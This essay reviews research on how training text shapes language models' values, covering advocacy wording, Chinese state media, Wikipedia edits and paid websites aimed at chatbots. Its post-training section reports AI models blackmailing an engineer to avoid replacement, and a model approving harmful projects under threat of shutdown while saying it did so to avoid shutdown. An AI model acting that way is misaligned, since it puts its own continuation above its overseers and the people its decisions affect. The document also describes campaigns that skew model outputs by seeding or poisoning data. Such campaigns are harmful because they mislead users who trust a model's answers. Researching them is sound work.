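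R assigns equal influence to a word of campaign literature and a word of a ministry's report. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, tested whether wording changes how much a passage influences a model. They used 1,000 pairs of passages about animals, with each passage around 140 characters long. The passages in a pair share a topic but differ in one of ten features. In a pair that differs in moral vocabulary, one passage says there is a "moral duty" to free animals trapped in ventilation shafts and calls neglect "cruelty", while the other says there is a "protocol" for removing them and mentions the risk of contamination.

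For each feature, they trained one copy of a base model on the 100 passages that had it and another on the 100 that lacked it. They then gave both copies 50 prompts, each with two possible endings that used nearly the same words about animals. One ending took the pro-animal side and the other acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion. The preference score for a prompt is

score = (1/n₁) log p(pro-animal ending) − (1/n₂) log p(other ending),

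where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the endings in tokens. The table shows how much higher the average score was for the copy trained on passages with the feature. An asterisk marks a result too small to rule out chance.

| Feature of the passages | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Mistral, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013* |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
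| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043* |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | +0.039* |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Events happening now | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging ("may", "possibly") | −0.142 | −0.095 |

The tenth feature, writing in the first person, made no clear difference to either model.

Campaigners use moral vocabulary and describe severe harm, while official documents tend to use words like "protocol". Advocacy writing may therefore influence a model more per word than official writing does. If a campaign group wrote 20% of the text on an issue and each of its words moved a model twice as much as anyone else's, it would have a third of the total influence, since 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.33. The twofold figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. The hedging result suggests that academics,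 who qualify their claims, may have less influence than their share of the text implies.

Official writing also had some advantages. Abstract, operational descriptions left models more pro-animal than vivid sensory ones did, and many official documents state their conclusions without hedging. Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that appeals to trusted institutions were especially effective in their own machine-written documents. Brazilek and Dunn cite an earlier study of advocates' Wikipedia edits, in which concrete corporate commitments influenced models more than evaluative scorecards did.

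The wording experiment has several weaknesses. Before any extra training, both models preferred the pro-animal ending for 48 of the 50 prompts, and most training runs on the smaller model weakened that preference. Wording therefore mainly affected how much of an existing preference survived. Some pairs also differ in more than wording. For example, a passage that calls neglect cruel and one that warns of contamination give different reasons for helping the animal. The researchers repeated each run five times with the same 100 passages, so their significance tests don't show that other passages would give the same result. Most of the largest effects were much smaller on the bigger model. Brazilek and Dunn end with advice for people who write about animal welfare, so the study is partly a guide for advocates.

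### Does post-training remove the effect?

Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, based on Olmo 3's, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. They then repeated the test with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with added positive documents. That 25-point gap was down from 36 points before post-training, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the prompts differed.

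After post-training, the model trained on the negative documents made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may represent it more distinctly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. If so, removing a group's objectionable text from a corpus could make bad behaviour harder to correct later. But adding negative documents only late in training caused a lasting increase in misaligned choices, and the researchers have no clear explanation for the difference.

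Post-training can also shift values in directions the developer did not intend. The model trained on positive documents became slightly more misaligned after post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to safety examples that focused on users' dangerous requests rather than on deception or power-seeking by the AI itself. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, traced a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through post-training and found that its safety-related values strengthened during supervised fine-tuning and weakened during DPO.

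The effects were less persistent in other experiments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that trace amounts of slanted text shifted base models, but less of the shift survived post-training in larger models.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one copy of a model on pro-animal documents and another on pro-animal questions and answers. The first scored 76.8% on their animal-welfare test and the second 40.4%. This gap almost vanished after both copies were trained on unrelated instruction examples. The scores were 47.9% and 41.7% after 2,500 examples, and 52.2% and 51.7% after 5,000, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison is confounded because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers did. Scores also depend on general skill at answering questions, which unrelated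 training can improve.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training explains why their result differs from that of Tice and colleagues. They added their documents after the model's post-training, whereas Tice and colleagues added theirs before it. But in another of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiments, which began with a base model, supervised fine-tuning also sharply reduced the effect. The amount of text may be a better explanation, since Tice and colleagues used about a thousand times as much and spread it throughout pretraining. Most real campaigns would fall far short of that amount, although several years of coverage by a large news agency might come closer.

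### What it takes to reverse a preference

Liu and colleagues tested whether more balanced data could correct a model that already favoured one group. They trained 11 copies of Llama on data mixtures ranging from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic, then trained each copy again on every mixture. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on nearly balanced data removed any starting preference. DPO on balanced data left the preference largely in place, and reversing a strong preference took a clear majority of answers from the opposing party. With fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO in that order, no mixture could restore balance for 4 of the 11 starting points with Llama, 5 with Qwen and 8 with an older Olmo model.

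This fits Bhatia and colleagues' results. A developer could turn a skewed base model into a balanced assistant by choosing the fine-tuning examples well, but would struggle to correct the effects of poorly chosen ones later. However, the preferences that Liu and colleagues removed came from an earlier round of fine-tuning, and preferences learned in pretraining may respond differently.

An even score on the test also doesn't prove that the earlier preference is gone. Liu and colleagues took models that ended up favouring Democrats and halved the parameter changes from the final stage of training. In two-stage models that had first learned Republican answers, 59% of the Democratic answers switched back to Republican ones, compared with 13% in those that had started neutral and 1% in those that had been Democratic from the beginning. The later training had not fully erased the Republican preference.

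Preferences can also return through data that contains no opinions. Developers often train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". Liu and colleagues had skewed teachers answer 5,000 questions from each of three tests, on mathematics, general knowledge and the meaning of pronouns, and trained students on the answers. In every combination they tried, students leaned in the same direction as their teacher when asked about politics, education-related divides or religion. A developer who balances the opinions in its post-training data could still pick up another model's skew by training on that model's answers to math questions.

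### Training that carries over to new situations

Developers can't write examples for every issue on which a corpus might be skewed, so post-training has to generalize to issues its examples don't cover. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has studied this by testing models in fictional scenarios that give the AI a reason to act unethically. In the best-known scenario, the AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

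*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) argues that Claude 4 models failed such tests because their safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. In situations unlike those chats, the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AI characters, probably including those in science fiction. As evidence, the paper reports that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

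They compared several kinds of corrective training, using the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests:

| Training data | Amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
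| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice conversations matched the best result with about 1/28 as much data, even though they looked much less like the tests. The model trained on them also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests improved the test results but did not improve the audit results as much. The quality of the advice also mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the company's principles, the rate was 19%.

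Kutasov and colleagues also cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training a base model on machine-written texts about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, which is closer to Tice and colleagues' result than to Brazilek and Tidmarsh's.

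These are a company's findings about its own models, and they concern acts such as blackmail and sabotage that almost everyone condemns. Nobody has shown that the same methods would correct a one-sided account of rent control or fishing quotas, where reasonable people disagree about the correct answer. If Kutasov and colleagues' explanation is right, though, a skew from pretraining should be most visible on subjects that post-training covers least. A developer is likely to include examples about abortion and gun control. The resulting chatbot may answer questions on both very carefully, but it could still repeat the most prolific publisher's view on whether to close a particular bay to fishing.

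## State-controlled media: six linked studies

A government that controls its country's press can have many newspapers print the same article and can stop others from publishing a reply. Such governments should be the most likely to have a strong presence in training text. Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this in *State media control influences large language models* (2026), which combines five studies of China with a sixth covering 37 other countries. They mainly studied models from OpenAI and Anthropic, American companies that the Chinese government doesn't regulate. Earlier warnings about Beijing's influence on AI had focused on models built in China, such as DeepSeek, according to a news report by Osmonbekov (2026).

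### State text in a training corpus

The researchers started with two collections of state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or selected for distribution. One contains 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier project had attributed to central government scripts. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

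For the first study, they looked for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus derived from Common Crawl. It has 189 million documents. They listed every run of five consecutive words in each document and measured the overlap between two documents by their cosine similarity,

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times run i appears in each. They counted a similarity of 0.2 or more as a match. If two pages each contain 500 different runs, they need at least 100 in common to match. Two research assistants checked pairs just above this threshold. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, from each other or from a shared source, and the other put it at 95%.

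The search for state text matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. The rate was similar for documents about football or the weather, but it ranged from 3.3% to 24% for documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the subjects that matter most to the state.

Waight and colleagues note that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That ratio compares state text copied anywhere on the web with pages on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, 0.13% of documents matched, which lowers the ratio to about 12. Most matches with state text cover only part of a page, so the state's share of the words is probably below 1.64%.

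Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's site, a machine manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction. The researchers suggest that some of the text comes from outlets that have to carry government scripts, and that more of it is official wording that has spread across the Chinese internet. Sorting websites by purpose, as Longpre and colleagues did, would attribute much of this text to businesses and private individuals.

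Official websites also publish a lot themselves. Government and court web addresses supplied 1.65% of the documents. Adding the matched documents found outside government and news sites brings the total to about 3%.

### Phrases the models had memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data secret, so in the second study the researchers looked for traces of it in the models' output. Models can sometimes reproduce text from their training data, especially if it appeared many times. The researchers selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text, and about as many that were typical of the other text. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorised if changing fewer than 40% of the characters would turn the continuation into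 the real ending.

The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for the ordinary web phrases. Official slogans might simply be easy to guess, so the researchers measured how predictable each opening was, using its entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of cases in which the opening continues in a particular way. H is zero if there is only one continuation. In a sample of CulturaX, this was true of 44% of the ordinary openings but only 6% of the state ones. Predictability therefore doesn't explain why the models knew the state phrases so well.

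A model could learn a slogan from any page that repeats it, including one that criticizes it. So the researchers also tested the models on three-sentence passages, chosen at random from widely reprinted scripts, to find out whether they had been trained on whole articles. The models could reproduce some of these passages too.

### Training a model on scripted news

The third study tested whether state text in a corpus affects a model's answers. It gave additional pretraining to copies of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had been trained on very little Chinese. One copy trained on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, and a third on general Chinese web text without the state-coordinated documents. The two sets of news articles were similar in topic, year and length. All copies then received the same post-training, mostly in English,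 so that they could answer questions.

The researchers asked each copy, in Chinese, 144 questions about China. GPT-4o compared each answer with that of a copy that had only the post-training, and chose the one more favourable to China. When a copy had been trained on 6,400 scripted articles (at most 3.3 million tokens), GPT-4o chose its answer almost 80% of the time. If the articles had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. This figure measures how often the answers were more favourable, but not by how much.

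The table illustrates the size of the change by summarising answers to "Is China an autocracy?" after 64,000 documents of each kind.

| Additional training text | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| General web text | Yes, and the Communist Party leads the government |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, China is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
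| Scripted news | No, China is a democracy |

All three kinds of text made the model more favourable to China overall, and scripted news had the largest effect. Part of the shift therefore comes from learning Chinese or from opinions common on the Chinese web. Even the copy trained on general web text described local elections as fair and part of a multi-party system. The difference between the two kinds of news is stronger evidence that scripting has an effect, although the researchers matched the articles only on broad topics such as business or local politics.

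The effect spread to other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles, and weaker in Korean. English answers changed less than Chinese ones.

One of *Nature*'s anonymous referees objected that training a small model on almost nothing but propaganda was bound to affect it, whereas commercial models learn from huge, varied corpora in which propaganda is a small part and appears alongside neutral and critical text. Waight and colleagues replied that state text is not a small part of what CulturaX contains about leaders and institutions, and that their model went through post-training after it was trained on the scripted news. But they agree that the experiment shows only a plausible mechanism. Text seen late in training tends to have more influence, and the scripted articles came late. The effect also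 shrank when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, so a developer that does extensive post-training in Chinese might remove more of it. The researchers got similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this preregistered prediction. The researchers put 70 questions about Chinese leaders, institutions and the political system to GPT-3.5 in both languages. Nine research assistants then compared each pair of answers, translated into one language, without knowing which came from the Chinese question. They chose the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8% of the time,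 close to chance.

The researchers found the same pattern in four models when they used a language model as the judge and a larger set of questions. Checking a sample against human judgments changed the estimates very little.

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Within each company's pair, the larger model had the larger gap. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no consistent difference for Britain or the United States. This fits the state-media explanation, since Chinese state media also defend other authoritarian governments, but ordinary Chinese opinion could produce the same result.

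The fifth study used questions from real users instead of questions written by the researchers. It took 822 Chinese prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations donated by ChatGPT users, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer websites. All of them mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

In a separate sample of 98 WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, nearly half of the users wanted ChatGPT to write something for them, such as a school essay or a work document. If they publish the results, later models may learn from text that repeats the same slant and carries no sign of its origin.

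### Press freedom in 37 countries

In the sixth study, the researchers tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language, so that the country's own media probably supply much of the text about its politics in that language. Using 4,941 prompts, they asked four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in both the national language and English. They compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, compiled by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders.

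The less free a country's press, the more favourable the answers in its national language tended to be. The lowest category for press freedom included Turkmenistan, Tajikistan and Vietnam. In countries with the freest press, such as Norway, Denmark and Estonia, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or less so. The pattern was weaker for questions about individual leaders, particularly with the Claude models, whose answers tended to avoid judging them.

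The relationship held with other measures of press freedom and with Spanish in place of English. It mostly held with Chinese, though not for Claude 3 Sonnet. When the researchers asked about the United States in the same 37 languages, the relationship generally disappeared. This makes it less likely that models are simply more positive in the languages of less free countries.

### State media or national culture?

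A model could answer questions about China more favorably in Chinese than in English even if the Chinese press were free. Many people write warmly about their own country without the state telling them to, and much of the English text about China comes from foreigners who have no such loyalty. English answers are not a neutral baseline either, because English-language coverage may be unusually hostile to a particular government.

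The comparison between countries is the best evidence against ordinary patriotism as the explanation for the gap. If patriotism explained it, prompts in Danish and Norwegian should also produce more favourable answers about Denmark and Norway than English prompts do, and they don't. But countries with little press freedom differ from freer ones in other ways, including how much text they put online, and 37 countries are too few to separate all the possible causes. Fear of criticising the government is also part of how states control the media, but it is harder to measure than the number of scripted articles.

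Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of the six studies is decisive by itself, but argue that state media control explains all the results together better than any alternative. That is a reasonable conclusion about the direction of the effect. They do not estimate how much of the Chinese-English gap would remain if developers removed every scripted article, and nobody outside the companies can run that test on a commercial model.

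### Results on newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review. By the time it appeared, the companies had essentially retired the models in its figures, as the researchers explain in *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* (2026), an article for the website Good Authority. They therefore repeated the memorisation test and both comparisons between languages on newer models. The *Memorization Evidence* page of their project site lists ten of these, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers report that the results held and that newer models tended to be even more favourable to China when questioned in Chinese.

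DeepSeek V4 Pro exposed a weakness in the method. Because it strongly favours China in both languages, the gap between its Chinese and English answers is small. A small gap can therefore mean that state text has had little influence or that its influence has reached every language. To tell these apart, the researchers compared different models' answers in the same language, as described in *Cross-Model Audit*. They used a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each contestant a strength s and estimates the chance that A beats B as

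P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

One model "beats" another when it gives the answer more favourable to China. A model with twice another's strength would beat it two times out of three. This method ranks models against one another, so it can't show whether all of them have moved in the same direction.

### How a state gains its share

State media are usually free to read because the state pays for them, while many independent newspapers use paywalls and block AI crawlers. The FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that this difference in access also leads chatbots with web search to send readers to state media.

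Repetition adds to the state's share, even after deduplication. The researchers found 3.1 million matches in CulturaX, which had already been deduplicated. Most of the matched pages combine official passages with other text, so they differ enough that deduplication doesn't remove them.

Fixed phrasing strengthens the effect of repetition. Chinese officials and newspapers use set phrases for sensitive subjects, while independent writers who agree with one another seldom use the same wording. A model learns a set phrase more easily than the same idea worded a hundred different ways.

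Censorship is a form of negative publishing, since it raises the state's share without adding any text. Suppose that F documents favour a government and C criticise it. The favourable share is F / (F + C). Because

F / (F + C/k) = kF / (kF + C),

removing all but one in k of the critical documents has the same effect on the share as publishing k times as many favourable ones. With 100 favourable and 300 critical documents, the share is 25%. If censors remove 90% of the critical documents, it rises to 77%. To reach the same share by writing alone, the government would need 1,000 favourable documents.

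Yang and Roberts, two of the researchers behind the six studies, examined in 2021 how censorship affects language technology. They compared word embeddings trained on two Chinese online encyclopedias. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Baidu Baike operates under Chinese censorship, while Chinese Wikipedia is uncensored but blocked in mainland China. The two sets of embeddings linked concepts such as democracy, freedom and collective action with quite different adjectives. A developer who chose Baidu Baike for its size would have imported its associations without including any obvious propaganda.

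Waight and colleagues believe that states have so far influenced models mostly by accident, because the scripts were written for human readers. Governments now have a reason to do it deliberately, and some already pay for websites aimed at chatbots.

### Three conditions and a test on vaccines

The researchers extend their argument to any large institution that can make a lot of text freely available, including companies, interest groups and religious denominations. They expect its influence to be strongest under three conditions:

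- The institution produces a critical mass of a particular kind of content.
- It expresses its key ideas in very consistent wording.
- The language is scarce in training data and relatively exclusive to the country concerned.

An English-language campaign group fails the third condition and will probably fail the first on a popular issue. It is more likely to meet the first on an obscure subject that few others write about. Academics produce a critical mass of text in many fields, but they disagree with one another and vary their wording more than a censored press does.

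Waight and colleagues tested the idea outside politics with childhood vaccination schedules, which health ministries issue in standard wording and other organisations repeat. They collected 1,128 recommendations from 59 countries, each giving the age for one vaccine dose. They then asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, in each country's main language, for the recommended age.

The most common answer from every model was the American schedule, which Opus gave 65% of the time, GPT-4o 69% and GPT-4 78%. This is partly because many countries recommend the same ages as the United States. But even where a country's recommendation was different, Opus gave the American age 51% of the time and GPT-4 69%.

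GPT-4o was more likely to give a country's own schedule when a larger share of the language's speakers lived there. Where the local recommendation differed from the American one, it gave the local age an estimated 8% of the time for a country with 60% of its language's speakers, and 17% for a country with 98%. Even at 98%, the local ministry had far less influence on the answers than the United States. A parent who asks in the national language could therefore get a precise answer that contradicts the family doctor.

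Some of the errors may occur because models learned little about vaccination in smaller languages and default to the best-known schedule. But that gap also results from unequal publishing. American health agencies influenced answers in other countries without trying to persuade anyone there.

### Democratic governments in a crowded language

The six studies contradict the idea that governments in general are under-represented. In Chinese, state text is common on political subjects, and the models' answers lean in the same direction as that text. The idea fits democratic governments better, especially those that publish in English.

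A distinctive language doesn't by itself help a democratic government. All 37 countries in the sixth study had one, but governments in those with the freest press gained no advantage from it. Waight and colleagues suggest that competition between news outlets creates demand for negative stories. A Norwegian minister's speech, for example, reaches the web along with the opposition's reply and several critical columns.

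A British or American ministry has even less control, because it shares its language with journalists, academics, campaigners and governments around the world. The vaccine results suggest that neutral official text can still be very influential when others copy it as the standard answer. The ministry's arguments probably have less influence, since opponents can publish as much as they like. A model may learn a transport ministry's road-death figures from the ministry's own tables, but learn its case for a lower speed limit mainly from newspapers and campaigners on both sides.

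## Case reports: groups that publish in order to reach models

Chinese officials scripted news for human readers, and its effect on American chatbots was mostly accidental. Other groups, including volunteer Wikipedia editors, a small research group and government contractors, now write for models. Finding a campaign's pages in a web archive doesn't prove that the campaign works, because the text must also reach a model through training or search and change the model's answers.

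### 125 edits to Wikipedia

The Pro-Animal Wikipedians are a loose group of volunteers who add sourced passages about animal welfare to Wikipedia articles on subjects such as restaurants, supermarkets and politicians. One addition records a restaurant group's promise to phase out eggs from caged hens, and a charity's complaint about its slow progress. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) studied 125 of the volunteers' edits, on 115 pages, using two methods of tracing influence and a training test.

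The first tracing method, TrackStar, starts from the gradient of a passage, which is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that passage more probable. A question has a gradient too. If the two point the same way, training on the passage should also help the model with the question. In simplified form,

score = (g_d · g_q) / (|g_d| × |g_q|),

where g_d is the gradient of the passage and g_q that of the question. The researchers took 36 pairs of sections, each pair from a single article, with one section on animal welfare and the other on something like the company's history. They then ranked all 72 sections for each of 80 questions about animal welfare, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Animal-welfare sections filled 68% of the top five places, against 50% expected by chance. For 90 other questions about the same companies and people, such as how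 many stores a supermarket has, they filled 51.7%.

MAGIC, the other tracing method, estimates the effect of removing a passage from the training data. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 118 passages from the edits and 118 unrelated pieces of Wikipedia, saving the model's state at every step. They worked backwards through those steps to calculate how much each passage had reduced the model's error on a question. They did this for five orderings of the passages. Every time, the ten most influential passages for the animal-welfare questions all came from the edits. For the other questions, four to six of the ten did.

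They left out groups of passages and compared the effects with MAGIC's predictions. The rankings matched perfectly in all ten runs, which is convincing even though the paper overstates the odds against a chance match. It puts the probability at less than one in 10²³ per run, but each run ranked only five groups, so the probability is one in 120.

For the training test, they trained one copy of the small model on the edits and another on the unrelated passages, then measured each copy's perplexity,

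perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)),

where n is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 8.4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 8.4 equally likely tokens.

| Additional training | Perplexity on animal-welfare text | Perplexity on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| The edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Unrelated passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

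On animal-welfare text, the copy trained on the edits had a perplexity 32% lower than the other copy's.

### How far the Wikipedia evidence goes

Brazilek and colleagues conclude that the edits have already shaped how the leading chatbots handle animal welfare. Their experiments don't show this.

Every comparison is between text about animal welfare and text about something else. Text on any subject would presumably do better on questions about that subject, whoever wrote it. The researchers acknowledge that they would need animal-welfare text by other writers to tell whether the volunteers' framing matters. They also chose not to use the earlier versions of the edited articles, because these share names and some subject matter with the new ones. But that overlap makes the earlier versions a good control, since only the edits would differ.

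MAGIC and the training test also relied on a high concentration of the edits, which made up half of the training passages for MAGIC and all of them for one of the two copies in the training test. TrackStar needed no such training, but it measures whether a passage would help a model, not whether the model was trained on it.

Brazilek and colleagues argue that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in a leading model trained on 15 trillion tokens. They compare that total with the small model's original pretraining, which they put at about one trillion tokens. But the training effects they measured came from at most 236 passages. If the 118 edited passages average 300 tokens (an invented figure) and a leading model is trained on each of them nine times, as the researchers assume, the edits would make up about one token in 47 million. The assumption of nine repetitions is also generous,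 at least for Olmo 3, whose developers used the average Wikipedia token less than once in pretraining.

The perplexity result is also uncertain, because some of the improvement could be memorisation. In the abstract, the researchers call the animal-welfare text "held-out", meaning that the model had not trained on it, but according to the methods section, they tested both copies on the same two sets of passages used for training. Even on new text, better prediction would not show that the model had adopted the text's values, since a model trained on a slaughterhouse's press releases would get better at predicting those. The researchers say they did not measure what a chatbot tells its users.

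Brazilek works for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, the organisation behind the animal-welfare experiments described earlier, and Gnauck belongs to the Pro-Animal Wikipedians. They disclose these ties and say the paper doesn't argue for any particular editorial content, but they present Wikipedia editing as a practical, low-cost tool for advocacy groups.

The study shows that a small set of short, factual passages can change how a model predicts text on one subject while barely changing its predictions about the same companies' other affairs. It also shows that a few volunteers could add such passages to more than a hundred Wikipedia pages without breaking the site's rules. A better test of values would be to train one copy of a model on the articles as they were before the edits and another on the edited versions, then ask both copies questions that don't mention animals, such as which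 of two supermarkets is the better employer or where to buy eggs. If the copy trained on the edited articles mentioned caged hens more often, the edits would have made animal welfare more salient in its answers.

### A training corpus supplied by advocates

Northen and Wang (2026), of Bioaligned Labs, want models to protect living systems even when users or employers press them not to. Their paper, *Teach reality, not ethics*, offers a corpus that developers can add directly to a model's training, whereas Wikipedia editors have to hope that developers use their text.

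Northen and Wang built the corpus to teach models that human welfare and the natural world depend on each other, that irreversible damage destroys options whose value nobody yet knows, and that AI systems depend on both people and nature. They retrieved scientific papers on these subjects. Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote each paper as prose about a decision, and a second model checked that the result was relevant and pointed in the intended direction. Of the 2,653 cases that passed, 934 became training documents. The corpus totals 11.97 million tokens, including general text mixed in to preserve the model's other skills. Training on it takes hours on one to four processors. Northen and Wang excluded stories about what AI does for people or nature because they would have had to invent them. They also excluded any document that presented human absence or deprivation as good.

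In the main test, a model divides a quota between a harmful source and a harmless one. The researchers ran the test ten times for each combination of five scenarios and six levels of pressure, including a threat to shut the model down. Llama 3.3 made 70 harmful choices out of 300 before the training and none after it. Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 52 to 6. An early version of the corpus had much less effect on Qwen3-30B, which fell from 109 to 85.

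The results differed on a multiple-choice test, where Qwen3-30B almost stopped choosing harmful options but Llama still chose them in 64% of the irreversible scenarios at each of the two highest levels of pressure. Which model looks most improved therefore depends on the question format.

In another test, closer to real work, the model acted as a risk analyst and judged 47 development proposals that did not name the ecological harm. Under threat of being shut down, the untrained Qwen3.6 approved most of the harmful ones and wrote in its memo that it did so to avoid shutdown. The trained version declined most of them. When the instructions also told it to make the projects sound green, it still declined about half.

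Northen and Wang used a better control than the Wikipedia study did. They wrote a second corpus with the same length, style and reasoning but no living things in it, and training on it brought no improvement. But they ran this comparison on only one, smaller model. A corpus of ordinary ecology textbooks might also have worked as well as theirs. They trained each model only once, and the 300 decisions in the main test come from five scenarios that their own group devised.

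The corpus is less neutral than its title suggests. Every document is based on a real paper, but the checks for direction apparently selected cases that support the lesson. A paper reporting that a town got rid of malaria by draining a marsh might not have qualified.

Like the animal-welfare documents described earlier, this text was given to the models after their main training. The same text on a public website would probably have much less influence.

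### Israel's contract with Clock Tower X

Governments are also paying for text aimed at chatbots. Clock Tower X is an American firm run by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. It registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) on 18 September 2025, according to Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches and ChatGPT* (2025). The act requires people who try to influence American opinion on behalf of a foreign government to file their contracts with the US Justice Department. The firm's client was Havas, an advertising group working for the State of Israel. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine, found that the contract included "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

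That first contract was worth $6 million and ran to the end of 2025. Most of the work was aimed at people rather than models. The contract called for at least 80% of the content to be tailored to young adults on services such as TikTok and YouTube, with a minimum of 50 million views a month.

The sums then grew. A June 2026 Justice Department filing by Clock Tower X (2026) lists seven monthly payments of $4.5 million from April to October, totaling $31.5 million. Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war* had already described a further contract with a $6 million lump sum and $3 million for advertising. These amounts and the original $6 million add up to the $46.5 million that later reports give as the contract's value.

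The June filing describes every payment as "Digital Advertising" and gives the purpose as a national campaign against antisemitism. It doesn't mention chatbots. It is therefore unknown how much of the $46.5 million went to text aimed at models, and the share may be small.

The firm has set up at least 11 websites. Allyvia promotes the American–Israeli alliance, Paxpoint presents Israel as committed to peace, and Fact Signal is a fact-checking site. Most of the sites attract a few hundred visitors a month, as Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots How to Talk* reports in an extract from an investigation by the news organisation Drop Site. Within days of the American and Israeli attack on Iran in late February 2026, the network was publishing articles that supported it, according to Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026).

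Parscale told the Washington Examiner that the firm's filings had disclosed all of this, that the sites correct false claims by Iran, and that getting accurate information into AI systems is "ethical and critical". He denied running a foreign influence campaign. Each site does carry a notice at the bottom of the page saying it distributes material on behalf of Israel, and the FARA register lists 38 filings of the campaign's published material between 29 May and 2 August 2026. The sites' accuracy is disputed. One article asserts that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organisations, and another casts doubt on the Israeli military's killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian girl.

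Parscale's team told the news site Axios that it was "seeing success", but gave no data showing that the campaign had changed any model. In the spring of 2026 the Washington Examiner tried and failed to get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the sites. Correio do Brasil's *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026) reports that Drop Site got two other AI services to cite them that summer. When Drop Site asked Perplexity, an AI search service, whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, Perplexity answered yes and listed Allyvia as its top source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited the network. When Drop Site asked about the latest news on Paxpoint, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned that Israel was paying for the site, but Perplexity and Copilot did not. Perplexity's spokesperson replied that its links let people check the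 original text.

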